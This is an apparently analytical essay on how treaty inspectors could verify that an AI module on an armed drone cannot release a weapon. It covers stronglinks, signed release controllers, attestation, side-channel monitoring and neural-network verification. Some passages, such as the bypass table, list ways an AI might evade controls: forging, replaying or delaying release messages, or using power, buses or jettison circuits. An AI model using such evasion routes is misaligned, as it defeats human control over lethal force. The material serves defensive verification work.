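A nuclear weapon's vital parts sit inside a barrier called an exclusion region. The way in is a stronglink, a tough switch that stays locked until it receives a particular signal. A part inside the barrier, called a weaklink, fails early in a fire, for example, and disables the bomb before the heat can destroy the stronglink. The US government requires the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Donnell says no amount of testing could establish such figures because so many kinds of accident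 are possible, so engineers have to build safety into the design.

The stronglink's signal is a sequence of 24 events, each of which is either A or B. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze in which one wrong turn locks the switch. The choice of sequence matters because damaged equipment does not behave like a fair coin. Suppose that a fault produces A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, independently each time. The chance that it produces 23 As followed by one B is

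p²³(1 − p).

If p is one half, this is about 1 in 17 million. But if the fault nearly always produces A, so that p is 23/24, the chance rises to about 1 in 64. A sequence with 12 As and 12 Bs has the probability

p¹²(1 − p)¹²,

which is never higher than 1 in 17 million, whatever p is. Equal numbers are not enough, however. A live wire swinging between two contacts could produce ABABAB and so on every time, so the designers also make the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB about equally common. Spray and Cooper warn that real accidents may be worse than such formulas suggest.

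Two further rules make the method useful for arms control. The equipment between the crew and the stronglink must not store the sequence, and it must pass the events along one at a time, treating them all alike. The crew might supply the sequence by inserting a memory device that they otherwise keep separate from the system. If the engineers follow these rules, they need to be sure only of the device that sends the signal and the switch that receives it, and do not have to analyse how the equipment in between would behave in an accident. For the example drone, this suggests that a release message could pass through the secret flight computer without the inspectors having to open the computer.

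The sequence would not work for the drone, because it protects only against accidents. It is usually fixed and unclassified, and an AI that had it could send it perfectly. Spray and Cooper say the tamper warnings on the crew's console are meant for a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. The drone needs a signal that software on board cannot produce, even if someone designed that software to cheat.

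### A release controller for the example drone

A digital signature can provide such a signal. The operator's console signs messages with a secret key, and the release controller checks them with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The AI module therefore could not forge a release even if it read the public key. Some simpler schemes use the same secret key at both ends. The owner should avoid those, since a program that copied the key from the drone could then sign messages itself.

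The AI might also record a genuine release message and send it again later. To prevent this, the console would number each message, and the controller would refuse any number it had already accepted. The message would also need an expiry time, because an AI in the flight computer could hold it back and choose the moment of release. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second, a message that stays valid for two seconds lets the AI shift the release point by up to 100 metres. The controller would need its own clock to enforce the limit, since the AI could otherwise supply a false time.

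The inspector would then look for ways around the controller:

| Path | How the AI might use it | What the inspector would want to find |
|---|---|---|
| Data bus (a cable that several computers share) | It sends the bomb's release mechanism a direct command. | Only the controller has a wire to the mechanism. The bus ends at the controller. |
| Shared memory | It changes the "armed" flag or the controller's program. | The controller has its own memory, which no other device can write to. |
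| Power | It sends a voltage that triggers the mechanism, or disturbs the controller by varying its supply. | The mechanism needs a form of power that only the controller provides, and stays shut if the supply fails or surges. |
| Maintenance and debugging ports | It loads new code through equipment that a technician plugs in. | The controller has no such port, or the port has a seal and no connection to the rest of the drone. |
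| Emergency jettison | It drops the bomb through a circuit meant for emergencies. | Any jettison circuit also runs through the controller. |
| Sensors | It flies the drone into conditions that trigger an automatic release. | No sensor reading can cause a release without a signed message. |

The nuclear principles apply to several of these paths. A fault may put power on a wire that should carry none, so the release mechanism should not respond to any voltage that the drone's other parts use. Donnell also reports that Sandia requires at least three independent safety subsystems. The drone's owner could put two controllers of different design in series, so that a mistake in one would not be enough to drop the bomb.

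If the inspector finds what the table describes, the owner's argument would be:

1. The bomb drops only if the release controller operates the mechanism.
2. The controller does so only when it receives a correctly signed message that is new and has not expired.
3. Nothing on the drone can create such a message.
4. Nothing outside the controller can change its program, memory, clock or public key.
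5. The drone in service has the same hardware and software as the one that the inspectors examined.
6. Therefore no output from the AI can cause a release that the operator's console did not order.

The controller's rule for accepting messages is the easiest part to establish, because the program is short enough for engineers to formally verify. Inspectors can check most of the claims about wiring, power and memory by examining the hardware, if they can rule out hidden circuits in the chips. The drone in service may stop matching the inspected one as soon as someone changes the software.

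The claim that nothing on the drone can create a release message is the most vulnerable to a cheating owner. The owner controls the signing key and could put a copy in the AI module, which could then sign its own release messages. The controller would accept them, and the inspectors would not find the copy because they have agreed not to look inside the quarantine zone. HACMS did not face this problem because it was protecting the helicopter's owner from outsiders, and the owner wanted the keys to stay secret.

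Both parties could watch while a sealed device in the console creates the key and keeps it inside, but the Verifier would then have to trust that device. Or they could follow Mittelsteadt's tracing rule strictly and give the release controller its own radio receiver, with no wire from any secret part of the drone. The AI could not then deliver a forged message directly, but it might still transmit one by radio to that receiver, so inspectors would also have to check what the drone's transmitters can send. The extra receiver adds weight and cost, but it is worth having because the owner's claim would no longer depend entirely on a secret the owner keeps.

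## Showing that the device lacks the computing power

The owner of the example drone could avoid much of this work by proving that no computer on board is powerful enough to carry out an attack. Inspectors would then not need to read the software or worry about who holds the signing key. The argument is short:

1. To attack on its own, a drone has to find a target and follow it, which takes at least a certain amount of computation, memory, internal bandwidth and electric power.
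2. This drone has too little of at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot attack on its own, whatever software its owner loads.

Showing that a device lacks the computing power to run an AI system is attractive because new software cannot add a processor. Harack and colleagues would have the owner prove directly that the device has too little computing power. Mittelsteadt proposes a simpler test, in which inspectors look for AI chips, processors designed for the calculations that AI models perform. If a subsystem has no such chip and no connection to an AI elsewhere, he would assume that AI does not control it. He expects armed forces to object less to this than to a software inspection, because an inspector learns little by looking at a chip. He calls the method blunt and would use it mainly to pick out systems that need a closer look.

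Both versions work only if an autonomous attack needs more computing than ordinary weapons carry. For drones, that is no longer true.

### How little computing recognition takes

Suppose the example drone has to follow a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, or 22 metres a second. If the drone processes ten pictures a second, the car moves 2.2 metres between pictures. That is less than the car's length, so a program can easily match the car from one picture to the next.

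Small open-source recognition models contain roughly 3 million adjustable numbers and perform roughly 9 billion arithmetic operations on each picture. A hobbyist's single-board computer, with no AI chip, might have four processor cores that each run at 2.4 billion cycles a second and complete up to 16 operations per cycle. Its peak speed is then

4 × 2.4 billion × 16 ≈ 154 billion operations a second.

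| Resource | Rough need at ten pictures a second | Roughly what the drone has |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 90 billion operations a second | 154 billion at peak |
| Memory | 3 million bytes for the model, and tens of millions for working | Billions of bytes |
| Link from the camera | 12 million bytes a second | Over 100 million bytes a second |
| Electric power | About 10 watts | Hundreds of watts, mostly for the motors |

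Real programs do not reach a processor's peak speed. At half that speed, the board would still process eight pictures a second, and the car would move less than three metres between pictures. Once the model has found the car, following it can take even less computation, because the program only needs to search a small area around the car's last position.

An armed force would want to recognise targets from further away and in worse weather, which requires sharper pictures. Doubling a picture's width and height roughly quadruples the operations, so the same board would process only about two pictures a second. Doing the job well therefore requires a minimum amount of computing power. But a treaty would have to forbid doing it badly too, and an owner who wanted better performance could buy a faster board.

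The argument fails for the example drone because its AI module already recognises objects, as the bound allows. A programmer could turn this into an attack by adding one instruction to release the bomb when the model is, say, 90% confident of a match. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computing power, so no limit on the processor could prevent the release while still allowing the recognition.

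A limit that works today might also stop working later. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. The owner could then gain a forbidden ability without changing the hardware.

### Guidance modules in Ukraine

Many drones in the war in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching video from the onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last seconds of flight. The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes a module called TFL-1 that takes over the steering for those seconds.

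TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to Inshe TV's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays a report in Le Monde. About 20 brigades used it then, and it guided drones over the last 400 to 500 metres. By July 2026 its makers advertised a lock-on range of one kilometre against vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, according to 24 Kanal's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*. The pilot can correct the aim while the link lasts, and if jamming cuts the link completely, the drone goes on to hit the target.

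NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot selected a car on a dirt road, waited for a red flash on the monitor and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The drone's small computer runs a neural network that uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the drone company's founder, told NPR that this is very different from the AI in a self-driving car, and that such simple image-recognition tools can let a drone navigate, fly towards a target or choose one without a human. In the company's current drones, the pilot chooses the target.

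A rival module, AURA, runs on a single-board computer and finds and classifies vehicles itself, then outlines them on the pilot's screen, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Once the pilot confirms the attack, the drone homes in on the target even if it loses the link. The drone therefore already has the computing power for an autonomous attack and lacks only a program that confirms in the pilot's place.

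These modules have had mixed results. One Ukrainian unit hit the target with all of its first ten test launches, but a pilot from another said that only about half of 20 launches succeeded, Inshe TV reports. The makers say that TFL-1 multiplies successful hits by two to four, but Defence Matters found no published independent test data for that figure. An engineer in the second unit said that recognising people reliably would take better cameras, which suggests that the processor is not always what limits these weapons. Still, an armed force can afford many misses when a drone with AI guidance costs about $500, as the Vyriy 15 does according to *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026).

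A Verifier would want to know which processors these modules use, but press reports seldom identify them. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run their vision model on a cheap Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer much like the one in the calculation above. Russia is also fielding drones with partly autonomous navigation, such as the V2U, according to Ukrainian experts cited by RBC-Ukraine.

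### Do AI chips give an autonomous weapon away?

Mittelsteadt had good reasons to expect that inspectors would soon be able to recognise most devices with embedded AI by their chips. AI models do many multiplications that can run at the same time, and they tolerate imprecise numbers, so a chip designed for such work is much faster at it than an ordinary processor. In February 2021 he cited an estimate by McKinsey that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be designed for specific applications.

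The five years have now passed. Whatever share of the market these chips now have, their absence does not show that a small drone lacks the computing power, since an ordinary processor can be enough. Mittelsteadt allowed for this, but expected that a military spending millions on an autonomous aircraft would give it the best chips available, which still seems right. But the aircraft's owner may also want an AI chip for navigation or for sorting camera pictures, so finding one would not show that the AI can release a weapon.

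Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, agrees that finding an AI chip proves little, but holds that its absence is "strong evidence" against autonomy. How strong it is depends on how many autonomous weapons do without one. Suppose that 70% of autonomous drones have an AI chip, that no other drones do, and that an inspector thinks a particular drone equally likely to be autonomous or not. If the inspector finds no chip, the probability that the drone is autonomous falls from 50% to

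0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1) ≈ 23%.

That is useful evidence, but it is hardly enough for an inspector to certify a weapon. The true figure would probably be worse, because an owner who knows what inspectors look for can choose an ordinary processor. Kallenborn points out that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills to build, and that hobbyists have made autonomous paintball turrets. His inference is more reliable for drones recovered from a battlefield than for one its owner has prepared for inspection.

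The argument from computing power still holds for devices much simpler than the example drone. On a basic FPV drone, the camera may send its picture straight to the video transmitter, while a tiny processor with about a million bytes of memory keeps the aircraft level. The 3-million-byte model would not fit in that memory. Even if it did, the processor would need to receive pictures from the camera. If its only data link carries 115,200 bits a second, a black-and-white picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at eight bits a pixel, would take 21 seconds to arrive. A cheating owner could shrink the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and send it in 0.3 seconds, so the Verifier should insist on a wide margin or, better, on no link from the camera.

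Even then, the proof holds only until someone plugs in another board. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* that The Fourth Law says it designed its TFL-1 add-on to be produced in hundreds of thousands a month, at a price that would let every FPV drone have one. A limit on the built-in processor may prevent cheating by software update, but it does little against a cheap add-on that the owner's army already buys.

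States could restrict something easier to see, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest such rules as one way to make AI arms control verifiable. The rules could limit the damage each drone does, but they would not keep out a computer that fits on a small FPV drone. There is also little diplomatic demand for hardware limits. Harack and colleagues call an agreement of this kind a distant hypothetical, because states now talk less about what a weapon can technically do and more about whether it stays within a responsible chain of human command.

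For the example drone, the argument is most useful when applied to the release controller alone. That controller checks signatures and a clock, so it can have a slow processor, very little memory and no access to pictures. Confirming these limits gives an inspector a good reason, besides reading the code, to believe that the controller contains no recognition model. A simple rule such as "release after ten minutes" would still fit, but inspectors should be able to find it in such a short program.

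### Speed and altitude limits in satellite navigation

The shut-off in consumer GPS receivers looks like a precedent for limiting what a device can do. It works because an intercontinental missile travels at several kilometres a second, far faster than a car or a hiker. The receiver can also measure its own speed and altitude, the two quantities the rule concerns.

The receiver, however, has enough computing power to work out a missile's position, but a built-in rule makes it stop. That rule restrains customers who can neither alter the receiver nor build their own. The drone's owner is much better able to get around such a rule, because it commissions the electronics and writes the software.

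The drone also has no equivalent of the missile's speed. Recognising a truck to show it to the operator takes the same calculation as recognising it to bomb it. A chip that enforced rules on the AI would have to check something more complicated, and Harack and colleagues see three problems with that. The checks would use computing power that the weapon may need. Because they would run on the device, its owner could study them and find a way round them. Armed forces might also refuse a weapon that can shut itself down in battle.

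### Keeping the model in a data centre

OpenAI made a related argument in February 2026, after agreeing to supply models to the US Department of War for classified work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models will run only in the cloud (in data centres), not on "edge devices", which include equipment in the field such as drones. The company concludes that models deployed this way cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that "would require edge deployment".

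This argument has some merit, because jamming can cut a drone off from a distant model. DroneDJ (2026) makes a similar point about swarms, where each drone needs substantial processing power of its own because of interference and limited bandwidth. Keeping the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI run classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, which would be much harder on a drone in the field. But while cloud hosting lets the supplier check its customer, it gives a rival state nothing to inspect.

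The conclusion does not follow, though, because two models can share the work. Transformer points out that a small model on the drone can judge whether something is a target while everything else happens in the cloud. A large model might choose which road to search and what sort of vehicle to attack, and send those instructions before the link fails. With a $100 module, the drone could then select and attack a vehicle without a human, even though the large model runs only in the data centre. Anthropic, a rival AI company, reportedly turned down a similar compromise for this kind of reason. According to Hvylya, citing a source quoted by The Atlantic, the company thought the division between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient".

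Developers have proposed putting large models between commanders and drones. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites people who said that, in a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled swarms, OpenAI's technology would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions but would have no part in targeting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, Anthropic proposed a similar role for Claude and lost. A model that only translates orders could still affect what the drones attack if it got an order wrong.

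The noninterference test can cover a remote model if the parties count the model's outputs as the AI's and extend the test to the operator's console and the network behind it. Keeping the model off the drone prevents it from affecting the drone through the drone's memory and wiring, but it could still do so over the radio link. The Verifier would therefore have to trace every release command on that link back to a person.

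## Showing which software is inside, and that it stays there

An inspector could confirm that the example drone's release controller works exactly as the owner says, and a technician could load a different program that same evening. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. It is also one of Altmann's two reasons for calling advance confirmation "virtually impossible". The other is that software inspection is too intrusive. A separate release controller largely answers the objection about intrusiveness, but it doesn't address the update problem, because somebody could replace the controller's program too.

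The crudest remedy is to put the controller's program in read-only memory, which the factory fills when it makes the chip and nobody can rewrite. To change the program, the owner would have to replace the chip. If that took 20 minutes per drone, ten technicians could convert 500 drones in about 17 hours, so read-only memory would slow a determined cheat but not stop one. Replacing chips also breaks seals and involves people who may talk. Harack and colleagues list reinspection, whistleblowers, intelligence and captured wreckage as ways a hardware change might be discovered. However, read-only memory also prevents the owner from fixing a flaw in the program without replacing the chip. Most researchers therefore accept that software will change and try to make the changes detectable.

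### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short string computed from a program, which changes if the program changes. A toy version shows how it works. Computers store programs as numbers, so suppose that a very small program consists of 12, 7, 30 and 4. Start with the first number. For each number after that, multiply the running result by 31, add the new number and keep only the last three digits:

12 × 31 + 7 = 379

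379 × 31 + 30 = 11,779, which leaves 779

779 × 31 + 4 = 24,153, which leaves 153

The fingerprint is 153. If the owner changes the 7 to an 8, the same steps give 114. An inspector who wrote down 153 would know that something had changed, even without a copy of the program.

This toy rule is easy to cheat. An owner who changes the 7 to an 8 can also change the final 4 to 43, and the fingerprint is 153 again. Real fingerprints come from cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to prevent this. One of them, SHA-256, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two programs that share one. Mittelsteadt put all 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through it and got 64 characters. He warns that researchers have found weaknesses in hash functions that official bodies once recommended, so a treaty should allow for replacing the function.

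He also considers letting inspectors keep a scrambled copy of the program that still runs but that nobody can understand. This is a worse option. DARPA estimated that undoing the best scrambling then available took about a day, and a rival with a working copy could search it for weaknesses even without understanding it.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. Someone still has to examine the approved version once. After that, inspectors only need to compare fingerprints.

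### How regulators check slot machines

Gambling regulators have worked this way for decades. In Nevada and many other places, a regulator or an approved laboratory examines a slot machine's program before casinos may use it, and keeps a record of the approved version. Inspectors can later open a machine on the casino floor, compute the fingerprint of the program inside with their own equipment, and compare it with the record. Seals on the electronics compartment show whether anyone has opened it.

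Inspectors could check the release controller in much the same way, but almost everything else is easier with a casino. The regulator can demand the source code as a condition of the licence, and does not run a rival casino that would profit from reading it. The machine stays in one place, where inspectors can visit unannounced. The casino usually buys its machines from another company, so it may not have the skill to alter them. If a machine fails the check, the regulator can shut it down and fine the casino. A state, by contrast, designs, programs and operates its own drones, hides them from the people who want to inspect them, and answers to no regulator.

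Even with these advantages, the system has failed. In the 1990s, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose job was to look for flaws in such software, secretly altered machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern.

### Asking a device to report on itself

Inspectors cannot open every drone every week. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a weapon with a device that periodically computes and broadcasts a fingerprint of the weapon's software. But if the drone's ordinary software computed the fingerprint, it could be written to send the one the inspector expects instead of the real one.

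Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. It relies on a root of trust, a protected piece of hardware that holds a secret key, and takes four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The Verifier sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** A protected routine reads the device's memory and computes a fingerprint from the contents and the random number together.
3. **Signature.** The routine signs the result with the secret key.
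4. **Check.** The Verifier confirms the signature and compares the result with the one that the approved program would give.

The random number stops the device from replaying an old answer.

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, built a remote attestation system called VRASED for very small chips like those in utility meters. Such a chip would be about the right size for a release controller. VRASED assumes that an attacker already controls all the ordinary software on the chip. The attacker might try to read the secret key, or move a hostile program around the memory so that the measurement always misses it. Added hardware monitors seven of the processor's signals and resets the chip if any program other than the measurement code reads the key, or if anything else interrupts the measurement or accesses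 memory during it.

The group proved with a computer that the design has these properties. The work also exposed a flaw in an earlier system, SMART. After the chip is ordered to stop accepting interruptions, there is a short delay before it does so, during which an attacker could have stolen the key. SMART's designers had assumed that the chip stops accepting them immediately.

VRASED adds only 6.6% to the chip's look-up tables, the small blocks of logic that made up the prototype. It takes about 0.45 seconds to measure 4 kilobytes of memory at a modest clock speed. The controller can do nothing else during that time, so the drone's owner would want to run the check on the ground.

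The proof assumes that the processor works as specified, that the compiler translates the program faithfully for the chip, and that nobody attacks the chip physically. The last assumption is reasonable for an electricity company worried about hackers, but the drone's owner has physical access to the chip and may have manufactured it. An owner who knows the secret key could compute the right answer on a laptop while the drone holds some other program. The method is therefore only as secure as its root of trust, and the parties would have to create the key without revealing it to the owner.

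They should also change how the device signs its reports. In VRASED, the device and the Verifier share one secret key, so a dishonest Verifier could forge a report and accuse the owner of cheating. If the device used the same kind of signature as the operator's console, only the device could produce a report, and anyone could check it.

### Proving what ran

Attestation shows only what a memory contained when the routine measured it, so the owner could run a forbidden program, restore the approved one before the check and pass.

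*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, by De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), deals with this by having the device run the program first and measure it afterwards. The system, which later papers call APEX, has a one-bit flag that no software can write. Hardware sets the flag to 1 when the program starts at its first instruction. It resets the flag to 0 if anything interrupts the program, if the program stops before its last instruction, or if anyone alters the code or the result before the measurement ends. The signed report covers the program, the result and the flag. If the flag is 1, the Verifier knows that this program ran from beginning to end and produced this result.

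The group demonstrated it on a fire sensor. A fire department could confirm that a temperature reading came from the thermometer's pin and was not faked by malware. The extra hardware and VRASED together added 302 look-up tables to a processor that had 1,904. A proof took up to 0.9 seconds.

APEX does not check whether the approved program has bugs. According to *Tiny-CFA* (2020), APEX does not protect by default against attacks that hijack a running program, for example with an input that makes it run its own instructions in a harmful order. This is manageable for a release controller because the program is short enough for engineers to formally verify before installation.

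A bigger limitation of APEX is that the drone owner has to show that no other program runs. A proof that the approved program ran at 10:02 doesn't show what ran at 10:05, and an owner who wants to run something else won't produce a proof for it.

VRASED protects its key by checking where in memory the current instruction comes from, and it lets only the measurement routine, which is in read-only memory, read the key. An engineer could use the same kind of check to let only the approved release program operate the bomb's release mechanism. Other software could still run on the controller but could not cause a release. This would go beyond what VRASED and APEX do, though it would need the same kind of hardware monitor. It seems a better use of the idea than collecting proofs, because it prevents the violation and does not depend on the owner's cooperation after the inspection.

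### Proofs about AI models

VRASED and APEX run on chips that can address only about 64 kilobytes, far too little for a model that recognises vehicles. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI on a larger microcontroller with a camera. It produces a proof that a particular model turned a picture from the device's own camera into a particular answer, without showing the Verifier the picture or the model. The chip's most protected memory holds only tens of kilobytes, so the model runs outside it, in a compartment that the rest of the software cannot enter. The proof adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

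An armed force would want secrecy with so little overhead. But Kiri and colleagues assume that everyone can trust the company that supplies the model, which also writes the code that reads the camera. Under a treaty, the supplier would be the drone's owner or a firm working for it, so the Verifier would still need separate grounds for accepting both the model and the code. The design also doesn't cover attacks that modify the chip.

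Measuring a very large model takes longer, so *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes checking a few randomly chosen layers at regular intervals and resetting the device if one fails. Suppose that a model has 32 layers, the owner has altered one, and each check covers four. A single check finds the alteration with probability 4/32, or 12.5%. Twenty checks find it with probability

1 − 0.875²⁰ ≈ 93%.

That may be good enough for a phone, but a weapon might need the altered model for only one attack.

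None of this is close to routine use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found research on certificates that tie each output to its input and model, but no company that sells them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied data centres, where monitoring equipment can stay attached to the chips, and they expect that even there states could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially. Drones are harder to check because they fly away with their owner's software on board.

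### Listening to the chip

Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves whose pattern depends on the instructions the circuits are carrying out. Mittelsteadt proposes fixing a sensor to an inspected drone, recording the patterns that its approved software produces, and having the sensor report any other pattern. The sensor would not need access to the code. He thinks the signals from a complex machine are too garbled to reveal its algorithms, and he considers this an advantage because the owner has less to fear from the sensor.

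Mittelsteadt cites a 2019 experiment, funded by DARPA, that detected malware in this way more than 99% of the time. Continuous monitoring also requires a very low rate of false alarms, because they add up. If a sensor compares patterns once a second and wrongly reports a change once in a thousand comparisons, it will raise three or four false alarms in every hour of flight. A drone at war may well have to cope with ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers, all of which Mittelsteadt acknowledges affect the signal.

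The experiment also tested a different kind of adversary, with malware entering a system whose normal pattern the sensor already knew. A drone's owner could include the forbidden code from the start, so that the sensor learned it as normal, or keep the code inactive until a war. Code gives off no signal until it runs, so the sensor would first detect it during the attack that the sensor was meant to prevent. Replacing the model might also be hard to notice, because two models of the same design perform the same sequence of operations on different numbers.

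Harack and colleagues call the idea very speculative. They doubt it would work on weapons whose owner is trying to deceive the sensor, and they point out that the device has to be switched on. The problems of dormant code and the owner's head start seem harder to overcome than the interference, because a better sensor would not solve them.

### Tying one model to one drone

Some bounds depend on the model itself, such as a promise that a loitering munition will not switch targets after it loses its radio link. The owner then has to show that the approved model is the one on board. (Whether that model really keeps the promise is a separate and harder matter.) The least speculative method that Harack and colleagues describe would go like this:

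1. The parties agree on an approved model and record its fingerprint.
2. They load the model onto the drone in a facility that both have checked.
3. The drone's chip encrypts the model with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The parties record the fingerprint of the encrypted copy.
5. At later inspections, the Verifier computes that fingerprint again. The Verifier can see that the copy has not changed but cannot read it.

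The key might come from a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as the key. Disturbing the object destroys the key. An enemy who found the wreckage could not then recover the model, but an inspector might still be able to check the fingerprint. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware or facility that can do this, and they optimistically estimate that building them might take several years of focused effort.

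The method would show that the approved model is on the drone, but not that this model is flying it, because a second model stored in another memory chip could be flying it instead. The Verifier would have to combine the method with a search of the hardware or a proof of execution.

A stricter design would seal the chip in an enclosure that is itself the source of the key. Once the model is in place, the parties would blow fuses inside the chip so that it could never accept another. Nobody could copy the model to other hardware either. Harack and colleagues do not know whether such an enclosure could survive ordinary use. If heat, vibration or a drone's hard landing changed its shape even slightly, the key would be lost and the AI module would stop working.

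Chip licensing is less drastic. The chip would run only models that had a signed licence, which the parties would issue after examining the model. Harack and colleagues think that simple licences could be added to future chips, but reliable ones do not exist yet, and it is unclear whether a chip could enforce detailed conditions. Licensing is somewhat easier when a small model runs on a single chip, as it would on the drone. But recognition also runs on a hobbyist's computer that needs no licence, so an owner could leave the licensed chip in place for the inspectors and connect the camera to a cheap board elsewhere in the airframe.

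Another of their proposals does not rely on a secret key. The Verifier would send a chip a puzzle that it can solve in about 50 milliseconds only if the whole declared model is already in its memory. A chip running some other model would answer too late, because loading a large model takes seconds. This is a clever idea for data centres, but it fails for small drones. A recognition model of 3 million bytes, read from storage at 100 million bytes a second, loads in 30 milliseconds. The owner could even avoid loading a model during the test, since a computer with billions of bytes of memory can hold the approved model and the forbidden one at once.

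### The conflict with updates

Armed forces often update their software to repair faults and respond to what the enemy does. A chip that could only ever accept one model would prevent these updates, which Harack and colleagues consider a major technical and political problem.

The parties could instead control who may approve an update. *CASU* (2022) describes a system for small devices that installs new software only if it matches an authentication token sent with it. Normally the device's manufacturer would issue the token. Under a treaty, the release controller could require two tokens, one from each party, so that neither could change the program alone. The owner's rival could then veto repairs, which could matter a great deal if somebody found a dangerous flaw during a war. Still, a program that only checks signatures, message numbers and a clock should rarely need repair, and the parties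 could approve a spare version in advance.

With a ledger, the owner could update the model at will and account for each version at the next inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware could record the fingerprint of every model it loads, and when it loaded it, in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. But the Verifier would learn of a violation only afterwards, and would again rely on the hardware's secret key.

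How much this burdens the owner depends mainly on the bound. Under a no-access bound, the owner can still change the model freely, and Altmann's objection applies only to the controller's program and the chip that holds it. If the bound concerns the model's behaviour, every new version needs approval before the owner can use it. An owner that produces a new model each week and waits two weeks for approval would always be fighting with a model at least two versions behind its newest.

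## What can be proved about the model's behaviour

Some limits let the AI use a restricted function, but only in certain ways. For example, a loitering munition might be allowed to correct its course after the radio link fails, but not to switch to another target vehicle. A ship's automatic gun might be allowed to fire only at incoming missiles. Tracing the wiring cannot prove that the AI obeys such a limit, because the owner already admits that the AI is connected to the weapon. The owner has to show that the model obeys the limit on every input it could receive, and separately that the same model is installed in the weapon.

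Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove such statements mathematically. They choose a region of possible inputs and a property that the output must have, then give the network, region and property to a computer program. The program may prove that the property holds throughout the region, or it may find a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

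### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a gun fires when a network's output exceeds 1.5. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1: the brightness of the left half of a picture, a, and of the right half, b. It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

first neuron = a − b, or 0 if that is negative

second neuron = b − a, or 0 if that is negative

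output = first neuron + second neuron

The owner wants to prove that the gun never fires, whatever the brightness. Nobody can try every pair of numbers, so the program calculates with ranges. Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, and the first neuron lies between 0 and 1, as does the second. The output must therefore lie between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove that the gun never fires, because 2 is more than 1.5. The range is too wide because the calculation leaves out the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large at once.

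The program can get a tighter limit on the output by splitting the region at a = 0.5. If a is at most 0.5, the first neuron is at most 0.5 and the second is at most 1. If a is at least 0.5, the first is at most 1 and the second is at most 0.5. The output is at most 1.5 in both cases, and together they cover every possible input, so the gun never fires. If the gun instead fired at any output above 0.9, the program could find the counterexample a = 1, b = 0, which gives an output of 1.

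The best current programs calculate tighter ranges than these, but they still work by bounding and splitting, which can require too many splits. Each neuron of this type is either at zero or active, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. A good program has to rule out nearly all of them in bulk.

### How large a network can be

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had found a way to replace a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs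 between the tested ones.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, one of which was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when another aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, they found an input on which a network contradicted the original table.

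Nine years later, ACAS Xu is an easy test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs each solved all 186 of its problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each program proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the winning program proved all 18 properties set for that network.

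A small recognition model on a cheap drone has about 3 million parameters, so its size alone no longer prevents proofs about its behaviour. Language models that run on phones often have billions of parameters, far more than any model in the verification competition.

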